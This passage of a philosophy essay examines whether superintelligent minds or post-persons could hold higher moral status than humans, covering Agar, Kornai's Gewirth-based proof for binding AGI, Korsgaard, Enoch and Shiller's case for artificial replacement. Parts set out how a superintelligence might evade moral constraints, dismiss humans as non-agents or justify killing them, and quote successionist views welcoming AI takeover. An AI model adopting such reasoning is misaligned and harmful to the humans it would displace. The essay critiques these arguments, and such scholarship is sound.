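No greater mind has given a verdict yet, so step 7 is a forecast, which Agar bases on the pattern of three statuses. A student who can't solve a problem might guess that her professor would say the answer is 12, and become confident in that answer because he is usually right. But his skill gives her no extra evidence until he answers. Similarly, deferring to a greater mind adds nothing to the argument from the pattern until there is such a mind to ask.

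### Is morality enough like mathematics?

We can check the example about 0.99 recurring. If *x* = 0.999…, then 10*x* = 9.999…, and subtracting *x* from both sides leaves 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. We can often confirm an answer we couldn't have found ourselves. Few people could say which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but most can check by hand that 83 × 97 does. If a mathematician is consistently right about the claims we can check, we have grounds to trust her about the others.

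Some moral arguments are also easier to assess than to invent. Most people wouldn't have thought of comparing speciesism with racism, but they can follow Singer's comparison and decide whether it works. A greater mind that often gave us arguments like this, and convinced us, would earn some trust. But if Agar is right about inexpressibility, we won't be able to follow the greater mind's argument for its own higher status, so to accept it we would have to extend our trust from questions we understand to one we don't.

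A mathematician also gains nothing if 0.99 recurring equals 1, whereas a greater mind that decides it may experiment on humans gains experimental subjects. We wouldn't let a judge rule on a dispute over her own property, however well she knew the law. But humans are also judging their own case when they insist that nothing could rank above them, so self-interest is a reason to distrust both sides. A greater mind with nothing to gain, perhaps one ruling on a dispute between two other species, would be a more trustworthy judge.

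Step 5 is also doubtful, because a judge who learns more doesn't always get closer to the verdict she would reach if she knew everything. A juror who has heard only the prosecution knows more than one who has heard nothing, but she may be more likely to convict an innocent man. A greater mind like Chalmers's Vulcans might know far more than we do about almost everything but have no idea what pain is like, which matters a great deal to the verdict.

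Smith's account also gives humans more of a say than Agar's use of it suggests. The ideal judges presumably include us, as we would be if we reasoned perfectly. If perfectly rational humans would never agree that others may sacrifice them, then on this account it isn't true that others may, whatever a greater mind thinks. And if ideal judges would disagree forever, there is no truth for us to defer to. Smith was encouraged that people have gradually come to agree about slavery, workers' rights and democracy. But enslaved people and workers took part in those arguments rather than waiting for cleverer people to settle them.

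Rakić takes deference further than Agar does. He argues that post-persons would judge better than we do because they would be morally enhanced. He concludes that if they decided to annihilate us, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to go on existing. He thinks they probably wouldn't, because we already have more qualms about wiping out chimpanzees than cockroaches, and post-persons would have stronger qualms than ours and would owe us their existence.

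But better judges can still be wrong. A chess grandmaster usually makes better moves than a beginner but sometimes blunders. Rakić also takes enhanced morality to be mainly the motivation to act on one's moral beliefs, which could be false. An inquisitor who never wavered, for example, would have burned more heretics than one who sometimes gave in to pity.

### Sincerity, and verdicts in our favour

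Agar asks us to defer only to sincere minds, so we would need some way to tell whether a greater mind believed what it told us. One test is whether it accepts its own principle when the principle works against it. If it claims that its superior reasoning entitles it to sacrifice us, we can ask whether a mind equally far above it would be entitled to sacrifice it. We could also question several greater minds separately and see whether they agree. But a mind loses nothing by promising to submit to a superior who may never arrive, and one with enough foresight could accept real losses for years to win our trust. Even a sincere mind could be mistaken.

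If we should accept a greater mind's sincere verdict against us, we should also accept one in our favour. It might tell us that Buchanan was right and that we are its equals. Agar considers the hypothesis that no improvement in reasoning would lead cognitively superior beings to recognise a status above persons. He rejects it because of the pattern of three statuses, but the idea of deference itself gives no reason to reject it.

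A favourable verdict might deserve more trust than an unfavourable one. A confession is usually better evidence than a plea of innocence, because the person confessing has something to lose. Similarly, if a greater mind could use our bodies for research and told us it had no right to, it would be ruling against its own interests. The exception would be if it still needed us, perhaps to run its power stations, and was flattering us for that reason. The verdict might also go against our interests, since we would have to stop experimenting on monkeys if the greater mind added that they were our equals.

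A greater mind might instead decide that we aren't persons. Sparrow points out that we deny children personhood although they can reason to some extent, and post-persons might set a standard that we fail to meet. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might see us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason properly. We have less reason to defer on this question, because we know from experience what it is to give someone a reason and have her respond to it. Although a greater mind could show us that we do this badly, it could hardly show that we don't do it at all.

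Agar himself limits the authority of enhanced minds. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) explains that parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old join the army, because the adult she will become would know better. But an adult who doesn't expect to become a radically enhanced being needn't accept such a being's opinion that her love for her husband, or her lifelong passion for Jane Austen, is worthless. This is consistent with his view on deference, because it concerns what makes her life good for her, whereas moral status concerns what others owe her. But the two are connected, because how wrong it would be to kill her depends partly on how much she would lose, and she may be a better judge of that than the greater mind.

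### Creating beings who need more than we do

Agar argues that if post-persons are possible, creating them would be wrong because they would be "morally needy", meaning that their needs would take precedence over ours. We have no duty to create them, and if we don't, they will have no needs for anyone to meet.

Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat us exactly as we deserved. He argues that we could still object to the decision to create them, though not to how they treated us. He compares this with climate change making farmland scarce. If someone shared out the remaining land perfectly fairly, those who went hungry could blame the people who had caused the shortage, but not the person who divided the land.

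How much we would lose depends on when post-persons would be entitled to sacrifice us. McMahan discussed emergencies, in which killing a few people is the only way to save many. Agar adds the much more common cases he calls *supreme opportunities*, in which a sacrifice brings a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We don't allow lethal experiments on people, even to cure other people's diseases, but we do allow them on rhesus monkeys. Agar thinks this is because persons have the highest status of those involved. If post-persons existed, we would no longer have the highest status, and we might be ideal for testing their medicines because we would be their close relatives.

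Agar recognises another possible explanation, that nobody may experiment on persons because they are capable of practical reason. The arrival of post-persons wouldn't change that. He prefers his own explanation because a higher status seems to permit using whatever is below it. For example, we may feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to find treatments for humans. But carrots and monkeys also lack practical reason, at least of the kind that persons have, so both explanations fit his examples equally well. To decide between them, we would need to know what may be done to a being that has practical reason but a lower status than some other being, and we have never encountered one.

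Even if post-persons were entitled to sacrifice us, they might choose not to. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, expects them to resemble the best humans, who put others' interests before their own. Crutchfield cites Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life in 1943 to bring food and medicine to Jews hiding in the sewers of Lvov. But Socha was helping fellow humans, and very good people have often eaten meat without thinking it wrong. Sparrow is less hopeful, because humans exploit other primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do.

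### Compensated or outweighed?

Agar doubts that post-persons would give us enough in return for what we lost. Monkeys help scientists find treatments for Parkinson's disease, but we would treat every human patient before giving an expensive therapy to a monkey.

Douglas replies that this comparison ignores Agar's own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone. Monkeys may be worse off because we exist, but we often mistreat them. A fairer comparison would be with monkeys whom humans treated only in ways that morality allows. If morality required us to compensate them fully for any harm, our existence might not make them worse off, and post-persons might not make us worse off either.

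Douglas also argues that harms can be outweighed without being compensated. He imagines a world with all the sentient animals that exist now but no people. A God-like observer has to decide whether to create people, who will make the animals' lives worse but will often have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doesn't think it would clearly be wrong to create them. If he is right, it may not be wrong for us to create post-persons, even if we would be worse off.

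As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 people have a welfare of 10 each. We can create 100 post-persons with a welfare of 50 each, but every existing person will then drop to 8.

| | Without post-persons | With post-persons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| Post-persons | 0 | 5,000 | +5,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,800 | +4,800 |

Each of the existing people is worse off, so nobody has compensated them. Whether the post-persons' 5,000 outweighs the existing people's loss depends on whether the goodness of a life is a reason to create someone to live it. If Narveson is right that it isn't, only the loss of 200 counts. Douglas notes that we might instead turn some existing people into post-persons. If they remained the same individuals, even Narveson could count their gains.

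### Is the objection partial?

Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, accepts that post-persons are possible but accuses Agar of favouring ordinary persons. Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be bad because it would be bad for us. Persson replies that this doesn't follow unless the harm to us outweighs the benefits to post-persons, which Agar hasn't shown.

Agar (2013), in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, argues that significant benefits for enhanced beings can't make up for the victimisation of unenhanced humans, who would be the worst off. This reason needn't be partial to humans, since concern for the worst off could protect anyone, whatever their species. But it is odd to call the treatment "victimisation" if, as he assumed earlier, we would deserve it.

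We can test whether Agar's objection is partial to humans by applying it to Douglas's God-like observer. The observer has no duty to create people, people's needs would take precedence over the animals', and the animals would be the worst off. Agar's reasoning therefore seems to imply that the observer should not create us. If Agar accepts this, his objection isn't biased towards humans. If he thinks the observer may create humans but humans may not create post-persons, he has to find a difference between the two cases other than which side we are on.

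Our reaction to the observer's choice may not be impartial either. We are the beings the observer would create, so we have a motive to excuse the harm to the animals. A chimpanzee who could follow the example might find the choice much easier.

If the objection is impartial, it is a reason not to create a greater mind, but it gives a greater mind that already exists no reason to spare us. Such a mind could accept the whole objection and conclude only that it shouldn't create a mind greater than itself.

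## Kornai's proposal: does a greater mind's own agency commit it to respect humans?

A greater mind can hardly doubt that it does things for a purpose, even if it doubts that pain is bad or that being able to exchange reasons makes humans its equals. In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the Hungarian computer scientist Kornai tries to derive respect for humans from this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can act and reason at least as well as people can. Kornai argues that if an argument in Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) is conclusive, such a machine would contradict itself by violating the rights of other agents.

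### Binding a machine with a proof

Kornai wanted a guarantee that machines would not wipe us out, and he thought no physical lock could provide it. He calculated that a machine able to destroy us would be as dangerous as the natural causes of mass extinction if it made one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Nothing we build is nearly that reliable, and even the best measurements in physics are accurate to only about twelve digits.

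Mathematics seemed more promising to Kornai, who hoped that a proof could bind machines to morality just as proofs do in geometry. No machine, however clever, can square the circle with a ruler and compass, and we can be sure of this without knowing what it wants or how it works. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori add in *Safety without alignment* (2023) that a machine might outgrow any values we gave it, but its ability to follow a proof would only improve.

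But nobody can square the circle, even someone who has never heard of the proof, whereas a machine could kill humans even if doing so were inconsistent with being an agent. It would merely be contradicting itself, which Kornai admits is only mildly painful and something we do whenever we eat cheesecake we know we shouldn't. He speculates that machines that accepted Gewirth's argument might be fitter than machines that didn't, and might restrain them. Whether a machine would act on the argument is a separate question from whether the argument is any good.

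### Gewirth's argument, with a superintelligence as the speaker

Gewirth's argument is about *prospective purposive agents* ("agents" for short), beings that act for purposes or can be expected to. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* explains that the word "prospective" is there because you are still an agent while you are asleep. This is a lower threshold than Buchanan's, because an agent needn't be able to answer to anyone for what it does.

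Suppose a superintelligence is building a telescope on the far side of the Moon. According to Gewirth, it has to reason like this:

1. I am building a telescope because I choose to.
2. The telescope is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to build it, or to achieve anything else.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
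7. So all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

Humans are agents, so the superintelligence has to respect their freedom and well-being as well as its own. Gewirth calls this the *principle of generic consistency*. The argument shows only that every agent must think agents have rights, not that they actually do. That would be enough here, since the superintelligence is the one we are trying to convince.

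"Good" in step 2 means only that the agent thinks something is worth pursuing, so a burglar can call a burglary good. Even one of Chalmers's unfeeling Vulcans could accept this step. The argument therefore avoids having to explain pain to a mind that has never felt any.

Step 3 needs some adapting to fit a superintelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* lists three levels of well-being in his theory. The basic level includes life, health and food, the second includes not being robbed or lied to, and the third includes education and income. A superintelligence doesn't need food, but it needs electricity and working hardware, and it would build its telescope badly if someone gave it false data.

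But it may not need these things for every purpose. If it only wants the telescope to exist, and another machine could build the telescope sooner, it might gladly let that machine use it for parts. Gewirth could reply that it needed freedom to make that choice. But after making the choice, it would have no reason to want to stay free, whereas most humans want to go on living even if someone else could do their work better.

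### From needing something to having a right to it

Most critics attack step 5. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who denied that universal human rights exist, objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. If I have a right to something, others ought not to stop me from having it, but that doesn't follow from my merely needing it. He also thought that claiming a right makes sense only in a society with rules about rights, just as a cheque is worthless where there is no money. Gewirth could answer the second objection by dropping the word "right" and saying only that others ought not to interfere, but he would still have to show why they ought not to.

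If two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will support only one of them, each will fight for it, because he needs it if he is ever to do anything again. But he can fight without thinking that the other sailor is wrong to fight back.

Bernard Williams makes a similar point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent who needs freedom won't want a rule that allows others to take it away. But the agent doesn't have to make a rule that forbids them to, because it doesn't have to make any rule, so the superintelligence could just guard its telescope instead.

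Gewirth stresses that the right in step 5 is *prudential*, not yet moral. The agent claims it only for the sake of its own purposes. The right becomes moral when the agent extends it to everyone else. Treating the right as prudential at first makes step 5 easier to accept, but it causes trouble later.

Suppose "others ought not to interfere with me" means only that the superintelligence's purposes require others not to interfere. Generalising this gives the claim that every agent's purposes require others not to interfere. The superintelligence can agree that this is true of humans and still dismantle their cities to build telescopes. Suppose instead that the sentence means others have a reason not to interfere, whatever their own purposes are. Generalising this would protect humans, but the superintelligence does not have to make a claim that strong in the first place. Gewirth needs one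 meaning that would protect other agents and that every agent must accept.

The philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's best-known defender, adds a step to fill the gap. In the version he gives in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*, the agent first accepts that it ought to pursue its own freedom and well-being, because it needs them for its purposes, and then concludes that others ought not to interfere. But the first "ought" is advice to the agent based on its own purposes, while the second is advice to others, whose purposes may be different. Similarly, the fact that a burglar ought to wear gloves to avoid being caught doesn't mean that the police ought not to look for fingerprints.

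### What the computer checked

Kornai asked for a proof of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller supplied one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018) and added a stronger version in 2019. They used Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in less than a second. A second program confirmed that the premises are consistent, which matters because anything follows from premises that contradict each other.

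However, a computer can't tell whether the premises are true. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the annotated text of the proof, shows which ones it relies on:

| Premise, in plain words | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Whatever an agent acts for is good to that agent | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good to an agent, so is whatever the agent needs for it | Gewirth |
| Every purpose requires freedom and well-being | Gewirth |
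| An agent might have freedom and well-being, or might not | Added |
| If something is good to an agent as a matter of definition, and is possible, it ought to be so | Added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, following a passage in Gewirth |
| Something is impossible exactly when somebody interferes with it | Added |
| Whoever is an agent is one by nature, from everybody's point of view | Added |

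The fifth premise is the step from what is good to an agent to what ought to be so, which MacIntyre and Williams reject. The "ought" also isn't tied to any particular agent. If a human's freedom is, by definition, good to her, then she ought to be free, and this is as true from the superintelligence's point of view as from hers. An egoist would not accept this premise, because it already says that everyone must take other agents' needs into account.

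In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) acknowledge adding this premise and say it is the weakest they could find that made the proof work. They describe the issues they fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor and say they aren't trying to defend his theory. But this addition isn't minor if we want to convince a mind that doesn't already care about us.

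The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if a landslide traps a hiker and she can't possibly get out, somebody is interfering with her. A more careful version could probably avoid this, but it is hard to see how the proof could work without something like the fifth premise.

Kornai and colleagues describe the formal proof as the one he had asked for. It shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from a consistent set of premises. But Kornai had hoped the conclusion would bind any agent that could reason, with no further assumptions, and an agent can reject the fifth premise without making a mistake in logic.

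### Does it have to generalise?

Suppose the superintelligence does claim a right to freedom and well-being. It could say that it has this right because of its enormous intelligence, and that humans, who lack it, don't have the right. This is a version of the argument from greater capacities, and Gewirth has a good reply to it. If the superintelligence lost most of its intelligence, it would still have purposes and need freedom and well-being to pursue them, so it would still have to claim the right. Its real ground for the claim must therefore be that it is an agent, and humans are agents too.

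A critique of Gewirth that shares his book's title, *Reason and Morality*, argues that he hasn't shown that being an agent is the only sufficient ground an agent could give for its rights. Agents might base their rights on something fewer beings have, which would make rights unequal. The superintelligence could say that if its intelligence fell to a human's level, it would still need its freedom but would no longer have a right to it. Gewirth's reply rules this out only if an agent has to claim a right to whatever it needs, so the reply again depends on step 5.

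It is also unclear why a mind that nobody can threaten would claim a right. Humans don't claim a right not to be conquered by ants. A cautious superintelligence might worry that a still greater mind would arrive, but it could prepare by building defences.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) proposes that agents must generalise their reasons, rather than their rights. An agent may act on its reasons only if it can rationally believe they are consistent with everyone who has them acting the same way. This rules out lying whenever it is convenient, because if everybody did that, nobody would believe the lies. But lying relies on other people's trust, and the superintelligence may not need ours. Suppose it clears a city because it needs the land and the inhabitants can't stop it. Its plan would work just as well if every mind in that position did the same, so the test wouldn't rule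 it out.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, starts from what agents value instead of what they need. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who values anything must also value their own humanity, by which she means the capacity to reflect and choose what to do. This capacity doesn't depend on belonging to our species, so a superintelligence could have "humanity" in her sense.

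If we ask the superintelligence why the telescope is worth building, it might say that it wants to see distant galaxies. If we keep asking why that matters, it may eventually have to say that it has chosen to care about seeing them. Korsgaard thinks the superintelligence is then treating its own power of choice as the source of the telescope's value. It would be absurd to care about the telescope while thinking the source of its value was worthless, so the superintelligence must value rational choice. Humans also choose rationally, so it must value them too.

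Unlike step 5, this argument doesn't require the superintelligence to demand anything from anyone. But the superintelligence could say that it chose the telescope because it recognized that knowledge of distant galaxies is valuable in itself. Its choice would then not be the source of the value. Even if it were, something can give value to other things without having that value itself, just as a magazine editor can make a coat fashionable without being fashionable herself.

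Korsgaard also has to explain why the superintelligence should value our choices and not only its own. She argues that reasons are public, in the way that the meanings of words are. If I call your name as you walk down the street, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you have to respond somehow, even if only by deciding to keep walking. Similarly, when I tell you to stop hurting me, I give you a reason to stop. This seems true of people who live together. But a greater mind could understand my words perfectly and treat them only as information about what I want.

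### Declining to be an agent

If Gewirth or Korsgaard is right, a superintelligence that doesn't respect other agents is denying something essential to its own agency. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch asks why an agent should care about that. The superintelligence could accept being a "shmagent", a being that is very like an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to commit agents to morality, and still make plans and build telescopes.

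Enoch compares this with chess. Perhaps nobody is really playing chess unless she is trying to checkmate her opponent. But someone moving the pieces can still ask why she should try. Telling her that otherwise it won't count as chess doesn't answer her question, because she needs a reason to play chess rather than some other game with the same pieces.

Defenders of Korsgaard's approach often reply that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. Even someone who asks whether to be an agent is trying to decide what to do, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give us a reason to do it well. If a wizard forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you might still not care about winning.

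For humans, a shmagent is mostly a philosopher's invention, because we can't choose to lose our ordinary ways of deciding and resenting, but a machine might really be one. Kornai notes that a loose coalition of machines could deny that there is a single "I" to take part in Gewirth's argument, and that a superintelligence might have good reasons to reject our common-sense ideas about purposes and actions. In the lecture slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) suggests that a machine that can set its own goals has to declare that it can, and that by doing so it submits to Gewirth's principle. But a machine that knew this could avoid submitting by never making the declaration.

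Gewirth could object that a machine doesn't stop being an agent by refusing to call itself one. If it acts for purposes and needs freedom to achieve them, the steps of his argument apply to it. This is a fair answer to a machine that only disputes the word. But the steps would then have to work for anything that acts for purposes, including a mind that thinks about what it needs but never about what others owe it.

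### Do greater agents have greater rights?

If Gewirth's argument worked, it would give humans equality with a greater mind as well as moral standing. His *principle of proportionality* seems to threaten that equality. It says that when a quality justifies having a right, and the quality comes in degrees that matter to the justification, whoever has more of the quality has proportionally more of the right. We might therefore expect a superintelligence with a thousand times our agency to have rights a thousand times as strong.

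Beyleveld explains why a superintelligence wouldn't have a stronger claim to these rights than a human. A being has the rights in full because it has purposes that it acts for, and it either has such purposes or doesn't. Having them takes certain abilities, which come in degrees, but anyone with enough of those abilities is fully an agent. A superintelligence has far more than enough, but that doesn't make it more of an agent than a human.

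Gewirth can explain from his own argument why having more of a capacity should make no difference, which defenders of other thresholds struggled to do. He bases the right on an agent's need for freedom and well-being. A superintelligence can't act without them any more than a human can, so its greater intelligence doesn't make its need more absolute.

But a superintelligence might need much more to achieve the same level of well-being. A human can live on a few thousand calories a day, whereas a superintelligence might use as much electricity as a country. Gewirth deals with such conflicts by asking how necessary each thing is for action. By this test, a human's life comes before a superintelligence's extra computing power, because she can do nothing without her life, while the superintelligence can do a great deal without the extra power. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), he goes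 further, arguing that a man must not torture his mother to death even if terrorists will otherwise destroy a city with nuclear weapons. This is stronger protection than McMahan offered, since McMahan would let anyone's right give way if enough lives were at stake.

Kornai worries about machines that decide it is best to get rid of everyone except one family, like Noah's, and start again. Gewirth's principle forbids this, because it would mean killing agents. But the principle doesn't require humankind to continue, since no agent loses a right if people freely stop having children.

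### Would it count us as agents?

A greater mind could accept all of this and still deny that humans are agents. Kornai gives the example of goldfish, which people wrongly believed had a memory of only three seconds. A creature like that seems little more than an automaton, and nobody worries about its freedom. Kornai asks what would stop a superintelligence from taking a similar view of us. The formal proof doesn't help, because it assumes that this won't happen. Its last premise implies that any being that considers itself an agent is also one from everyone else's point of view.

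A choice can be predictable and still be a choice. A woman may know that her husband will order the fish, but he still considers the menu, has a reason for what he picks and would be annoyed if the waiter brought him something else. A superintelligence that could predict everything we did might think we were automata. But if it knew enough to predict all this about the husband, it would also know that he was acting for a purpose, and it would have to ignore that to treat him as a machine.

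A superintelligence might instead regard us as *partial agents*, beings with some of the abilities an agent needs but not enough of them. Gewirth thought that partial agents have rights in proportion to how close they are to being agents. But humans have a good answer, because the standard for agency is low. A child who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits is acting for a purpose. A superintelligence that wanted a stricter standard would have to explain why acting for simpler purposes doesn't count, when any agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its purposes, however simple.

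### Humans who are not agents

Newborn babies and people with very advanced dementia may act for purposes only in a rudimentary way, or not at all. Gewirth's principle of proportionality would give them some rights, though weaker ones than an adult's.

Beyleveld thinks Gewirth is mistaken about this and that partial agents have none of these rights. An agent claims the rights to pursue its purposes, so it can waive them when they get in the way. For example, a boxer waives his right not to be punched. A newborn can't waive anything, so Beyleveld concludes that she can't have rights of this kind. Any other protection we give her differs from these rights in kind rather than in degree.

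He offers a *precautionary* argument instead. We can never be completely certain that a being isn't an agent, and if it is one, we would wrong it terribly by treating it as a thing. So we should take the possibility seriously, and more seriously the more the being resembles an agent. Beyleveld developed this argument for embryos and fetuses, but it is stronger for a baby who turns towards her mother's voice.

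But we are cautious because we are ignorant, and a greater mind would know more. If it could examine a baby's brain in detail and became almost certain that she had no purposes, it would have only a very weak reason to protect her. It might find a little agency that we had missed, but we can't count on that.

Gewirth's theory also protects some non-agents for the sake of agents. A superintelligence that harmed a baby would cause terrible distress to her parents, who are agents. The baby may also become an agent, and injuring her now would wrong that future agent. Beyleveld points out that this second reason applies only if someone means to let her grow up, so it doesn't forbid killing her painlessly. An orphan with a permanent and very severe disability would have neither kind of protection.

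In her later book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that when we treat our own ends as worth pursuing, we value ourselves as beings for whom things can go well or badly, not only as rational beings. Most of what we want, such as food, comfort and company, matters to us because we are animals. Consistency then requires us to value other creatures for whom things can go well or badly, including babies and sheep. This would protect the orphan, whoever her parents were and whatever she could do. But the argument depends on our already valuing something in ourselves that we share with her. A superintelligence that had never been hungry, hurt or lonely might find nothing of the kind in itself to value.

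## Shiller's proposal to replace humanity: do humans have a value that better minds cannot replace?

Even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would permit humankind to die out by no longer having children. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should choose this ending once we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours. Shiller is writing about a human decision, but a greater mind could put the same proposal to us. We couldn't easily call that mind selfish, since it might be asking us to make way for beings other than itself.

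### Choosing better children

We can set out Shiller's argument in six steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally. They will be able to fall in love, for example, and write novels about self-doubt.
2. We will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. So artificial beings could have much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently.
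4. If we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Replacing humans gradually would cost the people now alive comparatively little.
6. So we should let humankind end and leave its resources to artificial beings.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people are alive, each with a welfare of 60. They can either have 1,000 human children, each also with a welfare of 60, or create 1,000 artificial beings, each with a welfare of 90. Having no human children would lower each existing person's welfare by 5.

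| | Existing people | Next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human children | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Artificial beings | 55,000 | 90,000 | 145,000 |

The next generation gains 30,000 and the existing people lose 5,000. If later generations are like the next one, each of them also gains 30,000, but the loss doesn't recur. Ten generations would gain 300,000 in total. Shiller thinks these continuing benefits make the reason for replacing ourselves much stronger.

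The two possible generations are the same size to answer people, like Narveson, who think we have no reason to create extra people just because they would be happy. Someone with that view can refuse to replace a small population with a large one. But here 1,000 beings will come into existence whatever we choose, and we decide only how good their lives will be. Shiller compares this with Julian Savulescu's view that parents who can choose between possible children should have the one likely to have the best life.

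Shiller calls premise 4 the *Future Beneficence Principle* and defends it with the example of climate change. Most of us think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving later generations a ruined climate. Yet our energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffered from the ruined climate would probably never have existed under a better policy. We therefore can't have made them worse off. Our mistake seems to have been choosing worse lives over better ones, and we would be doing the same if we had human children when we could have created happier beings.

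We might reply that harming future generations differs from failing to improve their lives. A tenant shouldn't leave broken glass on the floor for the next tenant, but she needn't repaint the kitchen for him. Shiller answers that to tell harming from failing to improve, we need to know how things would have gone without our choice, and that there may be no answer when the whole future depends on what we choose. This seems less convincing about having children than about energy policy, because humans have always had children and presumably would continue to. Shiller's better reply is that most large policies both help and harm future people, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly ever adopt one.

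Premise 5 depends on how much people want human children and grandchildren. Shiller points out that the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial successors for company. Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring* and argues that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after we die. But a couple who longed for a baby might find artificial offspring a poor substitute. If each existing person lost 40 instead of 5, the total after one generation would be 110,000, less than the 120,000 with human children. After ten generations, however, the loss of 40,000 would be small beside a gain of 300,000.

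Some people would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that didn't evolve to be easy to fix. Others would say that our imperfections make our lives deeper. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be meaningless, but doubts that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to waste money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. If some imperfections are good for a life, we could build those into our successors.

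The first assumption is the riskiest, because we might give the Earth to machines that say they are happy but feel nothing, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Shiller calls this kind of doubt very reasonable, but warns that it gives us no moral objection to replacement and that better science might resolve the doubt. A greater mind might already know which machines are conscious. If it knew that our successors would be happy, we would need another reason to refuse.

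### Going extinct and being extinct

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. People might have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the last, but he doesn't want anyone to be killed or sterilised. He doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong, and he allows that people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have.

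In 2025, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished between *going extinct*, the process by which humankind ends, and *being extinct*, the state that follows. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved killing everyone. Torres describes three views about whether being extinct would also be bad:

| | A catastrophe kills everyone | Everyone freely decides to have no children |
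|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Bad, but only because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss view | Bad, and worse because of what is lost afterwards | Bad because of what is lost afterwards |
| Pro-extinctionist view | Usually a terrible way to reach a better state | An acceptable way to reach a better state |

Shiller's view doesn't fit neatly into any row. He thinks the world would be better without humans, but only if happier beings took their place. He would presumably consider a universe without minds a great loss.

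Some people who hold the further-loss view might deny that Shiller is proposing human extinction. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that other philosophers use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status. If a superintelligence killed every one of us, it would itself count as humanity on Bostrom's definition, so humanity would have survived. Two people who want to prevent human extinction may therefore want to prevent different things.

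### Welcoming successors

Some people in the technology industry are less careful than Shiller to distinguish replacing humans from killing them. One example is a quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. According to the New York Times's account, quoted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital beings of the future.

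The quoted passage gives only that one word of the argument in Page's own words, so we should be cautious about treating it as a worked-out position. It isn't a very good reply to Musk, because a man can object to being murdered by a more talented neighbour without being prejudiced against talent. Winning a competition for resources also doesn't make a mind better in any sense that matters morally, any more than it makes bindweed better than roses.

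People who welcome artificial successors are now sometimes called *successionists*, and some of them speak of a "worthy successor", meaning one that deserves to inherit the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by rewarding them for success, takes a similar attitude in a talk that the supplement also quotes. He asks his audience whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. He says that humans themselves succeeded many earlier forms of life, and that it is arrogant to think ours should last forever.

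Sutton's remark about arrogance has some force against anyone who thinks the universe must always have humans in it. But we can accept that humankind won't last forever and still object to being killed now. Nor does our having succeeded other species justify replacing us, since we may have been wrong to wipe out some of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly be accused of speciesism, since they say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build a superintelligence someday, but they object to building one soon because they expect it to kill everyone and make nothing worthwhile of the future. They think it might not be conscious, and they doubt that even a conscious one would want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds.

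Soares illustrates this with a parable about a machine that burns every human for fuel, destroys the young civilisations around other stars and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but nobody watches them. The machine never had feelings, and it has since taken itself apart to make room for more puppets. A successionist who thinks any sufficiently complex future is good enough would have to accept this one.

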